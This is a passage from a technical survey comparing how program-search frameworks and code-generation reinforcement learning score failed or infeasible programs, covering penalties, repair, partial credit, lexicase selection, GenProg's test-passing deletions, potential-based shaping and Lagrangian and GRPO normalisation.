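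The results don't show that adaptive weights are better than fixed ones. The new bound for R(3, 13) came from a program with adaptive weights, but the one for R(4, 20) came from a program that fixed the penalty for four joined vertices at 1,000. Nagda and colleagues also found that a program that worked for one Ramsey number didn't seem to work for others, even in fairly long runs.

Some programs keep invalid graphs that have few violations. The one for R(4, 10) repairs them when it can't find a valid graph from scratch. Others build graphs from patterns that never contain triangles, so they only need to check the independent sets.

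### OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

The open-source frameworks OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve treat incorrect programs differently. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenEvolve as having no correctness gate, while ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs to produce new ones. The paper compares both with GEPA, which fully tests a new program only if it first does better on a small batch of cases.

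The comparison covered ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling and network control. Each framework ran three times per problem with each of two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 100 iterations per run. According to the text, OpenEvolve had the best result in nine of the 20 combinations of problem and model, ShinkaEvolve in eight and GEPA in six. These counts add up to 23, but they should add up to 21 because there was only one tie. By the average scores in the results table, OpenEvolve was best in ten, GEPA in seven and ShinkaEvolve in four, counting the tie for both frameworks.

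In a direct comparison of those averages, OpenEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve in 12 of the 20 cases. But ShinkaEvolve did better on both problems with a deadline constraint like the workshop's. In these, a program decides when to run a job on cheap cloud machines that may disappear at any moment, and it is valid only if every job finishes on time. Lower costs are better:

| Problem and model | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
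|---|---|---|
| One region, GPT-5 | 112.7 ± 4.2 | 107.2 ± 1.7 |
| One region, Gemini 3 | 107.4 ± 2.7 | 105.0 ± 5.0 |
| Several regions, GPT-5 | 81.47 ± 0.05 | 79.84 ± 0.65 |
| Several regions, Gemini 3 | 80.77 ± 0.71 | 80.26 ± 1.07 |

These results don't isolate the effect of the gate. ShinkaEvolve also favours parents that are novel or have had few children, puts six other programs in the prompt, and makes extra model calls every ten iterations to summarise what has worked. Any of these could explain a difference. With three runs each, some of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

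OpenEvolve has no gate, but whether it uses a graded penalty depends on the evaluator, which decides what an invalid program scores. If the evaluator returns zero for every invalid program, OpenEvolve can keep those programs but can't rank them against each other, so the comparison could be between two kinds of flat rejection.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) tested several parts of its framework separately on packing 26 circles into a square. The tests varied how the framework picks parents, how it chooses between language models and whether it filters out near-duplicates, but not whether incorrect programs can be parents. ShinkaEvolve found a record packing with only 150 programs, so a gate clearly doesn't prevent good results on that problem. But a feasible starting point is easy to find there, as it was for packing squares.

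The treatment of failures may also matter less once a search is going well. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program during a run and sent each one to a model ten more times. In the median case, all ten new programs ran and passed the evaluator's checks. A gate has little to reject at that stage, although these prompts are probably better than average because they had already produced a breakthrough.

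### Advice on smooth scores

Cheng and colleagues recommend smooth scores and advise giving invalid programs "penalized scores" instead of zero, because a failed program may contain useful logic. In one of their OpenEvolve runs, for example, on the scheduling problem with several regions, some programs from iterations 5 to 12 cut costs aggressively but fell too far behind to meet their deadlines. Cheng and colleagues believe these failures guided the search towards the more balanced policy found at iteration 63.

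Their experiment on learning from failures instead tested an automatic retry, which they added to OpenEvolve so that the model could fix a failed program. On a problem about ordering database transactions, repairing a syntax error improved the final score by a factor of 1.1. On another problem, a retry turned a program that had timed out after 600 seconds into one that ran in 2.6 seconds and was the best of the run.

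Both examples show that a failed program can be close to a very good one. They support keeping failures, but not specifically by giving them a penalised score. A graded penalty might not have kept either program, because syntax errors and timeouts are hard to grade.

### Repair with written feedback

A repair step lets the model try again before the search applies its rule for failed programs. ShinkaEvolve uses a simple version for edits that it can't apply or that touch protected code. It prompts the model for a new edit and includes a message about what went wrong.

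*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version. An agent built on a language model usually rereads the whole history of its task before each action. The search looks for a short program that reduces this history to the facts the agent needs. A candidate is feasible if the agent keeps at least 90% of its usual success rate and reads less text than it does with the starting program.

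When a candidate is infeasible, a language model compares the agent's failed attempts with attempts that used the full history. It writes an explanation of what information is missing, and another call to the same model revises the program. This repair process can run up to three times. The search adds only the best of the original and repaired versions to the population.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the search on ten families of household and science tasks in simulated text environments. The model's first program was feasible in only two of them. Across all ten searches, the best program so far improved 26 times, ten times with a program as the model first wrote it and 16 times only after repair. The final programs cut the text the agent had to read by up to 71%, with no detectable overall loss of success.

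The 16 improvements suggest that repair was useful, but they don't measure its benefit. The search could repair each new program up to three times, so repaired versions may just have had more chances to succeed. Chittepu and colleagues didn't compare this with a search that spent the same computing time on new candidates instead of repairs.

### Whether error messages can replace the number

For the household tasks, a 60% success rate shows only that a program is inadequate, while feedback can show that the agent forgot which cupboards it had searched. Messages are also useful for failures that are hard to grade, such as syntax errors, where the message usually gives the line to fix.

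The search still needs a score to decide which infeasible programs to pursue. In Chittepu and colleagues' system, all four versions of a program may be infeasible after the third repair, and the search must keep one. It chooses using a fitness score based on the agent's success rate, minus 0.0005 for each token (a word or part of a word) the agent reads per step.

Chittepu and colleagues don't explain whether infeasible programs receive an additional penalty, but one may be necessary. Suppose the agent succeeds 76% of the time with its full history, and a feasible program must reach 68.4%. Without an additional penalty, a feasible program with 74% success and 500 tokens would score 0.74 − 0.25 = 0.49. An infeasible program with 60% success and 100 tokens would score 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and rank higher. Even with written feedback, the search still has to weigh the objective against the constraint.

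Messages also help only if they reach the model, and Google's advice is inconsistent on this point too. Google Cloud describes failure logs as useful for later analysis but not as a search signal, yet it describes the evaluator's architecture as passing logs and failure details into later prompts. Both could be true if the logs inform the model but don't affect which programs it sees. In that case, a score of −10¹² would keep most of those logs out of the prompts, because the failed programs would rarely be selected.

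More text feedback isn't always better. Cheng and colleagues varied how much feedback the model received on the single-region scheduling problem. Costs fell by 7.7% when it saw only the total cost, by 13.0% when it also saw the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it saw a detailed breakdown of every case. They attribute the last result to overfitting. The evaluator still needs a number to rank the cases and find the five worst.

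A search could sensibly use error messages to repair programs and a graded score to choose which programs to repair. An error message and a few retries may be enough for code that doesn't compile. When a schedule misses deadlines, the number of missed deadlines is easy to compute and lets the search compare hundreds of failures without another model call.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared a graded penalty with a hard gate in an otherwise identical system. The closest evidence comes from Georgiev and colleagues, who remark, without giving figures, that continuous scores worked better in some cases. Google's advice, the Ramsey search and the comparison of frameworks do not show how large the effect is.

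A fairly simple test would use one framework, one model and a set of problems on which feasible programs are rare at first, and change only how infeasible candidates are scored. The first version would give them all the same failure score. The second would rank them by violation but keep them below every feasible candidate. The third would score them by f − λv, so that some could outrank feasible ones. Comparing the first two versions would show whether ranking by violation helps, and comparing the second and third would show whether it helps to let infeasible programs outrank feasible ones.

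The runs would have to start from the beginning, because a scoring rule changes which programs become parents, and its effects accumulate over many steps. Pelleriti and colleagues published tools for rerunning individual steps of a recorded search, but these would not capture the accumulated effects. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since by Cheng and colleagues' figures, running all ten of their problems three times under each of the three rules would cost at most about $1,700.

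## Partial credit in genetic programming, program repair and code-generation training

Researchers who train language models to write code have compared hard constraints with partial credit by changing only how failed programs are scored. Program search still lacks such a comparison. In code-generation training, the hard constraint is that a program must pass every test. The usual relaxation gives partial credit for the share of tests passed, which makes the violation measure v the share failed. There is usually no other objective to weigh against v, so every positive λ gives the same ranking.

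The designer still has to consider how to weight the tests, because the fraction passed counts every test equally, whether it checks an empty list or the hardest case in the specification. Partial credit also assumes that programs passing more tests need fewer edits to become correct.

### When the wrong program passes more tests

Suppose a program has to count the late orders in a list. Four of the five test lists contain no late orders and the fifth contains three, so the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3. The search has produced three candidates:

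| Program | Outputs | Tests passed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always returns 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Due-today: also counts orders due today | 1, 2, 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Off-by-one: starts counting at 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 0 | 5 |

The due-today and off-by-one programs each need a one-character fix. The constant program contains no counting code, yet it passes the most tests.

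Different tests could reverse the ranking. If every list contained late orders and none contained an order due today, the constant program would fail all five tests and the due-today program would pass all five, even though it is still wrong.

### Summed error and lexicase selection

Genetic programming evolves programs through random mutation and recombination. It often scores a program by its total error over all the tests, which gives some credit for an output of 4 when the answer is 3. This does not help in the example, because the constant program also has the lowest total error.

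Lexicase selection compares programs on one test at a time instead of adding up their test scores. To pick a parent, it puts the tests in random order and keeps only the programs with the best result on the first test. Among those, it keeps the best on the second test, and so on until one program remains. If several remain after the last test, it picks one at random. It draws a new order for each parent, and the designer sets no weights.

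The list with three late orders comes first one time in five. Only the due-today program gets that list right, so it becomes the parent, even if the other 99 programs in the population are all copies of the constant program. A tournament would instead draw two programs at random, with replacement, and keep the one that passes more tests. The due-today program would then win only if both draws picked it, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

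Lexicase selection has weaknesses too. The off-by-one program never becomes a parent, because some other program beats it on every test. The mix of tests also acts as a hidden set of weights. If 99 of 100 test lists had no late orders and the due-today program failed all 99, lexicase selection would pick it only 1% of the time.

*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that lexicase selection outperforms tournament selection and other methods on PSB1 and PSB2, two standard sets of program-synthesis problems. One explanation is that methods that add up errors across tests seldom select specialists, programs that do well on some tests and badly on others. The paper also warns that the results depend on population size and the number of generations.

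The exact filtering procedure may not matter much. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) compared the original procedure with a faster variant based on selection probabilities, and found no significant difference in how well they solved program-synthesis problems. When both methods used only a sample of the tests, the variant did significantly better on two problems. A language-model search could use either method, since both need only each program's result on each test.

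### GenProg and the patches that deleted code

Automatic program repair was an early test of partial credit on real software. *GenProg* (2012), by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a system that evolves changes to a faulty program. The user supplies tests that the program already passes, to represent behaviour to preserve, and at least one test that it fails because of the bug. In 77% of its trials on 16 programs, GenProg found a change that made the program pass all the tests.

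*Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer) describes GenProg's score as a weighted sum of the tests a program passes. Tests that the original program failed typically get more weight, to steer the search towards fixing the bug. A program that does not compile scores zero.

The extra weight works like a penalty weight, with the same kind of crossing point. Suppose a program passes ten tests worth 1 point each and fails one worth 10, so it scores 10. A patch that removes the faulty feature passes the 10-point test but breaks three of the others, so it scores 17. In general, a patch that fixes the bug outranks the original program whenever the weight of the bug's test exceeds the number of ordinary tests the patch breaks.

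In an example from Le Goues and colleagues, a web server crashes on a malicious request, and a patch replaces the whole request-handling function with a line that returns nothing. This prevents the crash, but the server no longer serves pages. GenProg would not accept the patch as a final answer if a test requested a page, so the test suite has to cover everything the user wants to keep.

Researchers later reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large programs. In 2014, Qi, Mao and colleagues compared it with RSRepair, a system that tries patches at random. On 23 of 24 bugs, RSRepair needed fewer patches and fewer test runs than GenProg.

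In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) then examined the patches GenProg reported for the 55 bugs. For 37 of the bugs, none of the patches produced the right outputs, even on the tests used to accept them. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, the usual signal for success, and ignored its output.

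GenProg had correctly fixed only two of the 105 bugs. Of its 110 patches that produced the right outputs on every test, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. Qi, Long and colleagues therefore built Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correctly fixed three of the 27.

GenProg produced no patches when rerun with repaired scripts and additional tests, possibly because its search space contained few correct patches. A scoring rule can't guide a search to a program outside its search space. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but GenProg's contained only three of those patches.

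Another possible reason is that the score rarely rewarded partial progress. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a patch that did half of the necessary work passed no more tests than the original program.

The comparison with random search is weaker evidence against partial credit than it seems. For 14 of the 24 bugs, the RSRepair patches that Qi, Long and colleagues analysed also gave wrong outputs on the tests. Much of the comparison therefore measured how quickly each method found a patch that a faulty script would accept.

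### Measuring progress inside a test

*Designing Better Fitness Functions for Automated Program Repair* (Fast, Le Goues and colleagues, 2010) had already identified the flat score as a problem. It describes a bug whose repair requires two new function calls, one to lock a shared resource and one to release it. A patch that adds only the lock is half of the repair, but the patched program passes no more tests than the original. It may pass fewer, because an unreleased lock can freeze the program.

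One study measured the correlation between a program's score and its distance from a known repair. Distance was the number of edits, with less weight given to edits that had no effect on the repair. For a score based on tests passed, the correlation was 0.04. Earlier work had treated correlations between −0.15 and 0.15 as a sign of a hard search problem.

Fast and colleagues then recorded facts about each run, such as whether a variable was nonzero at a certain line. They looked for facts associated with failure in the original program and combined them into a score based on how a patch changed them. The correlation rose to 0.65. This shows that a run can contain far more information about progress than its pass or fail result. This information is harder to use on a new bug, because measuring the distance requires a known repair.

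*Branch distance* also uses values from inside the run, and it needs no known solution. It comes from search-based test generation, where the candidates are inputs and the goal is to find one that makes a program take a particular branch. If the branch requires x == 10, the violation is |x − 10|. If it requires x > 10 and x is a whole number, the violation is max(0, 11 − x). One can add the violations of two conditions joined by "and", and take the smaller violation for two joined by "or".

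If x is a 32-bit integer, a random guess satisfies x == 10 about once in 4.3 billion tries. A search can instead use the distance |x - 10|. Starting at 1,000, it takes a step of 1, then doubles the step for as long as the distance falls. When the distance stops falling, it goes back to a step of 1. This reaches 10 in just over 20 tries.

The method needs a branch condition that contains a measurable quantity. If the program first stores the result of x == 10 as true or false and then branches on the stored value, the distance computed at the branch can take only two values.

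Branch distance works well here because the search changes x directly. A search over programs changes the code, which affects the output in complicated ways, so a program's output can be close to the right answer when its code is not nearly right. The total error in the table measures the distance between the late-order programs' outputs and the right answers, and it favours the constant program.

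### Reward ladders

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, it writes a group of programs for each problem, and tests determine each program's reward. Training then makes programs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every program gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

CodeRL, an influential method from 2022, used a reward ladder with separate values for programs that failed to compile, crashed while running, failed at least one test or passed every test. A ladder can distinguish some failures that are hard to measure, since a program that runs is a step beyond one that does not compile. But it gives the same reward for failing one test as for failing all of them, so the three late-order programs would be rewarded equally.

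Ladders are still used for agents that repair code. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) describes one that gives 0.5 to repairs that run but only partly do what they should. An all-or-nothing reward gives those repairs 0, the same as complete failures. When training used the all-or-nothing reward, the share of repairs that compiled fell from 87.75% to 84.25%, and the share of successful edits from 79.1% to 71.7%. Accuracy changed much less, ending at 47.5% compared with 48.0% for an early version of the model.

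### All-or-nothing rewards against pass rates

Many recent training methods replace the ladder with the pass rate, the share of tests passed. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo gives harder tests more weight, and DELTA uses pass rates as a warm-up before switching to all-or-nothing rewards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pass rate itself helps in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*.

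They trained three models for 768 steps each, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. They used two training methods, GRPO and RLOO, which differ in how they compare each program with the rest of its group. The test set contained 403 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, two collections of programming problems. Pass@1 is the chance that one program from the model passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does:

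| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Pass@1 was nearly the same in three of the four comparisons and higher with the all-or-nothing reward in the other. Pass@16 was slightly higher with the all-or-nothing reward in all four. In the first row, the difference is seven problems out of 403.

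With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster from pass rates at first, but the advantage disappeared by the end. With RLOO, the early advantage was smaller. Using pass rates for the first 256 steps and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards gave a pass@1 of 40.6% and a pass@16 of 57.8%, almost the same as using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. An early advantage could matter more in a program search, which often stops after a few hundred candidates.

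### Why more feedback did not help

Li and colleagues first checked whether the pass rate was more informative than a yes-or-no score. They found that it was, since 77.5% of the groups in which rewards differed contained at least three different values. The feedback was no longer sparse, so they then looked at the direction in which it moved the model.

The late-order programs show how that direction can be wrong. Their pass rates are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.33, so training on this group makes the constant program more likely and the two nearly correct programs less likely. An all-or-nothing reward gives all three 0 and leaves the model unchanged.

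To see whether this happens in practice, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 programs passed every test. They obtained a correct solution to each from a stronger model, applied one training update based on pass rates, and measured whether that solution had become more likely. On most problems, its likelihood hardly changed. When they added a correct program to the group before the update, both kinds of reward clearly made the solution more likely. The test followed only one correct solution per problem, so it would have missed an update that made a different one more likely.

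A language model also sorted the failed programs into near-misses, which needed a small fix, and programs with a fundamentally wrong approach. On one problem, a program that multiplied all the numbers in a grid into one huge integer passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, more than a program with a better approach and a small bug.

Of the 392 problems, 318 had both near-misses and failed programs with a wrong approach. On 116 of those (36%), the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best near-miss. With other prompts and a different judge, the figure ranged from 29% to 37%. The pass rate is thus an unreliable guide but not a useless one, because the best near-miss did at least as well on most problems.

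A bad ranking may do less harm in program search than in training. If a search picks the wrong parent, it wastes an attempt, but the near-miss can stay in the database. Training changes the model, so a bad ranking makes it less likely to produce the better approach in future. The results are a reason for caution about pass rates in program search, though they do not measure the effect there.

### Correcting for easy tests

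Easy tests outnumber hard ones in many test suites. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a test easy if over 80% of the model's programs pass it. For 53% of the problems in one training collection, over 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before training began. A program can therefore earn most of the available credit without addressing the hard part of a problem.

The VeRPO method gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, and divides each test's weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. If all tests counted equally, the easy tests would together be worth nine times as much as the hard one. The division makes them together worth about the same as the hard one, and the extra weight for difficulty then makes the hard test worth more than the nine easy ones combined.

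Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve problems in up to four attempts. They tried partial credit alone and in combination with an all-or-nothing reward. The figures are pass@1 percentages, and Codeforces is a set of contest problems:

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing only | 34.68 | 30.64 |
| Plain share only | 29.41 | 29.64 |
| Plain share and all-or-nothing | 35.75 | 32.00 |
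| Reweighted share only | 37.62 | 31.14 |
| Reweighted share and all-or-nothing | 40.44 | 33.07 |

On Codeforces, replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the plain share of tests passed lowered results by over five points, while adding the share to that reward raised them by about one. When the tests were reweighted, replacing the reward with the share raised results by about three points, and adding the share to it raised them by almost six. Sparse feedback was a problem in these experiments, because rewards were usually identical within 60% to 70% of groups under all-or-nothing training. The plain share fixed the sparseness but still made the results worse.

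Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, but it did not help. They set the weights using three fixed models and did not correct for the number of similar tests. Wang and colleagues made that correction and recalculated their weights from the model's current programs. On Codeforces, difficulty weights without the correction scored 35.23, between the scores for the plain share of tests passed and the fully reweighted share.

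Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, found a much larger benefit from partial credit. They run the tests in order and count how many a program passes before its first failure. The reward is the square of that count as a share of all the tests. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward and passing the tenth adds 0.19. They compared this with a linear reward and an all-or-nothing one on Qwen3-4B-2507, using two versions of LiveCodeBench:

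| Training reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Linear | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

This seems to contradict the results of Li and colleagues, who also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. But Fu and colleagues included earlier attempts in the training data for the model to check and correct. Their all-or-nothing run also barely improved on the untrained model, so they were comparing partial credit with a weak baseline.

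Stopping the count at the first failure also changes the incentive. If the list with three late orders comes first, the constant program scores 0 instead of 0.8. If that list comes last, the program still scores 0.8 under the linear rule and 0.64 under the squared one. The order of the tests therefore affects the score as weights would, and it helps only if the tests that expose shortcuts come early.

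### Partial credit when the tests are wrong

If a test is wrong, a correct program fails it, and an all-or-nothing reward gives that program the same score as the worst failure. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, using tests written by a language model. Automatic checks removed about 30% of the tests, but about 10% of the rest were still invalid.

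Their reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests passed. A correct program that fails four invalid tests out of 40 therefore gets 0.09, which is far below the full reward but more than the 0.05 for passing half the tests. As in Google's tie-breaker rule, partial credit can rank failed programs, but they can never score above a program that passes everything.

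Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on three sets of tests and measured its score on LiveCodeBench:

| Training tests | All-or-nothing | With small partial credit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests from CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 | 0.89 |
| New tests, checked | 67.84 | 68.39 | 0.55 |
| New tests, unchecked | 66.02 | 67.21 | 1.19 |

Partial credit helped most with the unchecked tests, as one would expect if it protects correct programs from invalid tests. Making feedback less sparse probably explains less of the gain, because the model already solved each training problem in 20% to 90% of its attempts. Even at 20%, a group of eight programs has an 83% chance of containing at least one that passes every test.

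Results changed little when the maximum partial credit was set anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20, perhaps because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. With an all-or-nothing reward, replacing the existing tests with the new, checked ones raised the score by 2.43 points, almost three times the gain from adding partial credit to the existing tests.

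## Penalties as rewards in reinforcement learning

When unit tests supply the whole reward, the size of the penalty weight λ does not affect the ranking of programs, but it does once the reward includes an objective such as speed or completed work. Training can also change the effect of λ, because the most common methods rescale the rewards before updating the model.

Reinforcement-learning researchers faced a related problem in the 1990s. They wanted to give a learner extra rewards for progress without changing which behaviour was best.

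### Rewards for progress

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, since part of every lap earned a reward and the rest brought no penalty.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

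γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 1, the agent earns the increase in potential when it moves to a better state and loses the same amount when it moves back.

In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a line of four positions leading to a goal worth 100 points. Each move loses 1 point. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each position, a step back loses an extra 3 points. The round trip then loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

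The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T. A reward at step t counts γᵗ times its size, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the two ends:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The total is −Φ(s₀) if the final state has zero potential, or if the path never ends and γ is below 1, since the first term then shrinks to zero. This total depends only on the starting state, so the extra rewards change the value of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and a nearly best policy stays nearly best.

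*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the problem.

The choice of potential affects only how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner that goes without them but uses the potential to set its initial value estimates. A good potential therefore approximates the reward still to come. In one of the grid worlds that Ng and colleagues used, the agent loses 1 point per move and goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so a state ten squares from the goal gets a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5.

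### The guarantee and finished programs

A language model writes a program one token at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the path ends when the program is complete. Suppose Φ measures how promising a draft looks, with Φ = 0 for the empty draft and for every finished program, and γ = 1. Two programs might earn these extra rewards:

| Program | Potential: start, middle, last line, finished | Extra rewards | Total |
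|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 2, 5, 0 | +2, +3, −5 | 0 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | +1, 0, −1 | 0 |

The extra rewards can help a method that learns from each step, since they show early that the first draft is going well. But they do not distinguish between finished programs, so they have no effect on a method that only compares the programs' total rewards.

A penalty of −λv on a finished program is meant to do the opposite and give different programs different totals. It is equivalent to a final potential of −λv, but the theorem requires a final potential of zero, so its guarantee does not apply. If training originally rewards feasible schedules by their work and gives every infeasible one zero, A is the best of the four workshop schedules. If the reward becomes f − λv, A stays the best only when λ is above 20, the same threshold as in a search.

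### Raising the weight during training

Reinforcement-learning researchers often adjust λ automatically. They describe the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each action can incur a cost as well as earn a reward. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is a limit set by the designer. For a model that writes programs, the model is the policy, J is the average objective of its programs and J_C is their average violation. A limit of d = 0.1 missed deadlines would let the model miss one deadline in every tenth schedule. The constraint controls how often the model breaks a rule, so the evaluator still has to check each program.

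The Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximise J − λJ_C and updates λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

The weight λ rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls when violations are below the limit. If d = 0.1 and K = 10, a batch of schedules that averages two missed deadlines raises λ by 19. A later batch that averages 0.05 lowers it by 0.5. The update resembles that of the augmented Lagrangian, but the policy takes only a small training step before λ changes again.

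This can make training oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a four-legged robot incurred a cost whenever it touched a hazard, with a limit of 200 per episode. The cost and λ oscillated throughout training, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind. The weight λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost far below the limit, λ falls, and the robot starts touching hazards more often again.

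Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or overshoots that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. A larger K made the swings smaller and eventually removed them, but the robot earned less reward because λ jumped between extremes. Adding a term proportional to the current violation damped the swings and kept rewards high over a wide range of K. They also point out that multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the right λ ten times larger, so settings that work for one task can fail on another.

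*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends changing λ much more slowly than the policy, but the constraint can then stay broken for many steps before the penalty takes full effect. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller to reduce the oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised challenge even with a single λ.

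Oscillation probably matters less when the policy writes programs. A bad program in a sandbox does less harm than a robot that hits something, and the search can save every feasible program it finds. A hard constraint, however, requires d = 0, and since v is never negative, λ can never fall. It keeps rising as long as the model writes even an occasional infeasible program. Stooke and colleagues divide the combined reward by 1 + λ to keep the training steps from growing, so at λ = 99 the objective would have only 1% of the weight.

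### How normalisation changes the penalty

GRPO and many similar methods favour the programs in a group that earn above-average rewards. They first normalise the rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose every program in a group is infeasible and earns −λv. If the violations have mean m and standard deviation σ, the rewards have mean −λm and standard deviation λσ. A program's advantage is then

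(−λv + λm) / (λσ) = (m − v) / σ

The weight λ cancels, so λ = 1 and λ = 1,000 produce the same update. At any positive weight, schedules B and D, which miss one deadline each, get advantages of 0.71, and schedule C, which misses five, gets −1.41. Some implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so the cancellation isn't exact, but the difference is negligible unless λ is also tiny. The size of v still matters, because the advantages are all zero when every program in a group has the same violation.

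In a mixed group, a large penalty hides the differences between good programs. Suppose two feasible programs earn 0.8 and 0.9, and two infeasible ones both earn a failure score:

| Failure score | Advantage of the 0.8 program | Advantage of the 0.9 program | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.11 | −1.00 |
| −1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | −1.00 |
| −10 | 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.00 |
| −1,000 | 0.9999 | 1.0001 | −1.00 |

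With a failure score of −10, the mean is −4.575 and the standard deviation is about 5.425, so the two good programs are 5.375 and 5.475 above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the difference between them from 0.1 to about 0.02. The failures get about −1 in every row, so a harsher score does not discourage failure any further and only makes training treat the two good programs almost equally.

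A graded penalty can also let one program with a huge violation distort the advantages of the whole group. With λ = 1, suppose the rewards are 0.9 for a feasible program, −1 for each of two near-misses and −50 for a program with a huge violation. The advantages are 0.64, 0.55, 0.55 and −1.73, so training encourages the two near-misses almost as much as the feasible program. Capping v would prevent this, as would a function that levels off, like the tanh in Bérczi's score.

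### Normalising the objective and violation separately

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem for Lagrangian training in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They showed that combining the reward and cost before normalising multiplies each weight by the ratio of the standard deviations of the cost and the combined reward. The effective weight therefore changes from group to group, even if λ is fixed. They instead normalise the reward and each cost separately, then combine them using λ.

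Suppose two feasible programs have objectives of 0.8 and 0.9, and two infeasible programs, each with v = 1, have the same two objectives. The normalised objectives are −1, 1, −1 and 1, and the normalised violations are −1, −1, 1 and 1. At λ = 1, the advantages are 0, 2, −2 and 0. The gap between the two feasible programs is now 2, and a larger λ doesn't shrink it. But the weaker feasible program ties with the better infeasible one, so λ must be above 1 to rank the feasible program higher. Because λ is now in standard deviations of objective per standard deviation of violation, a threshold in points per missed deadline no longer applies.

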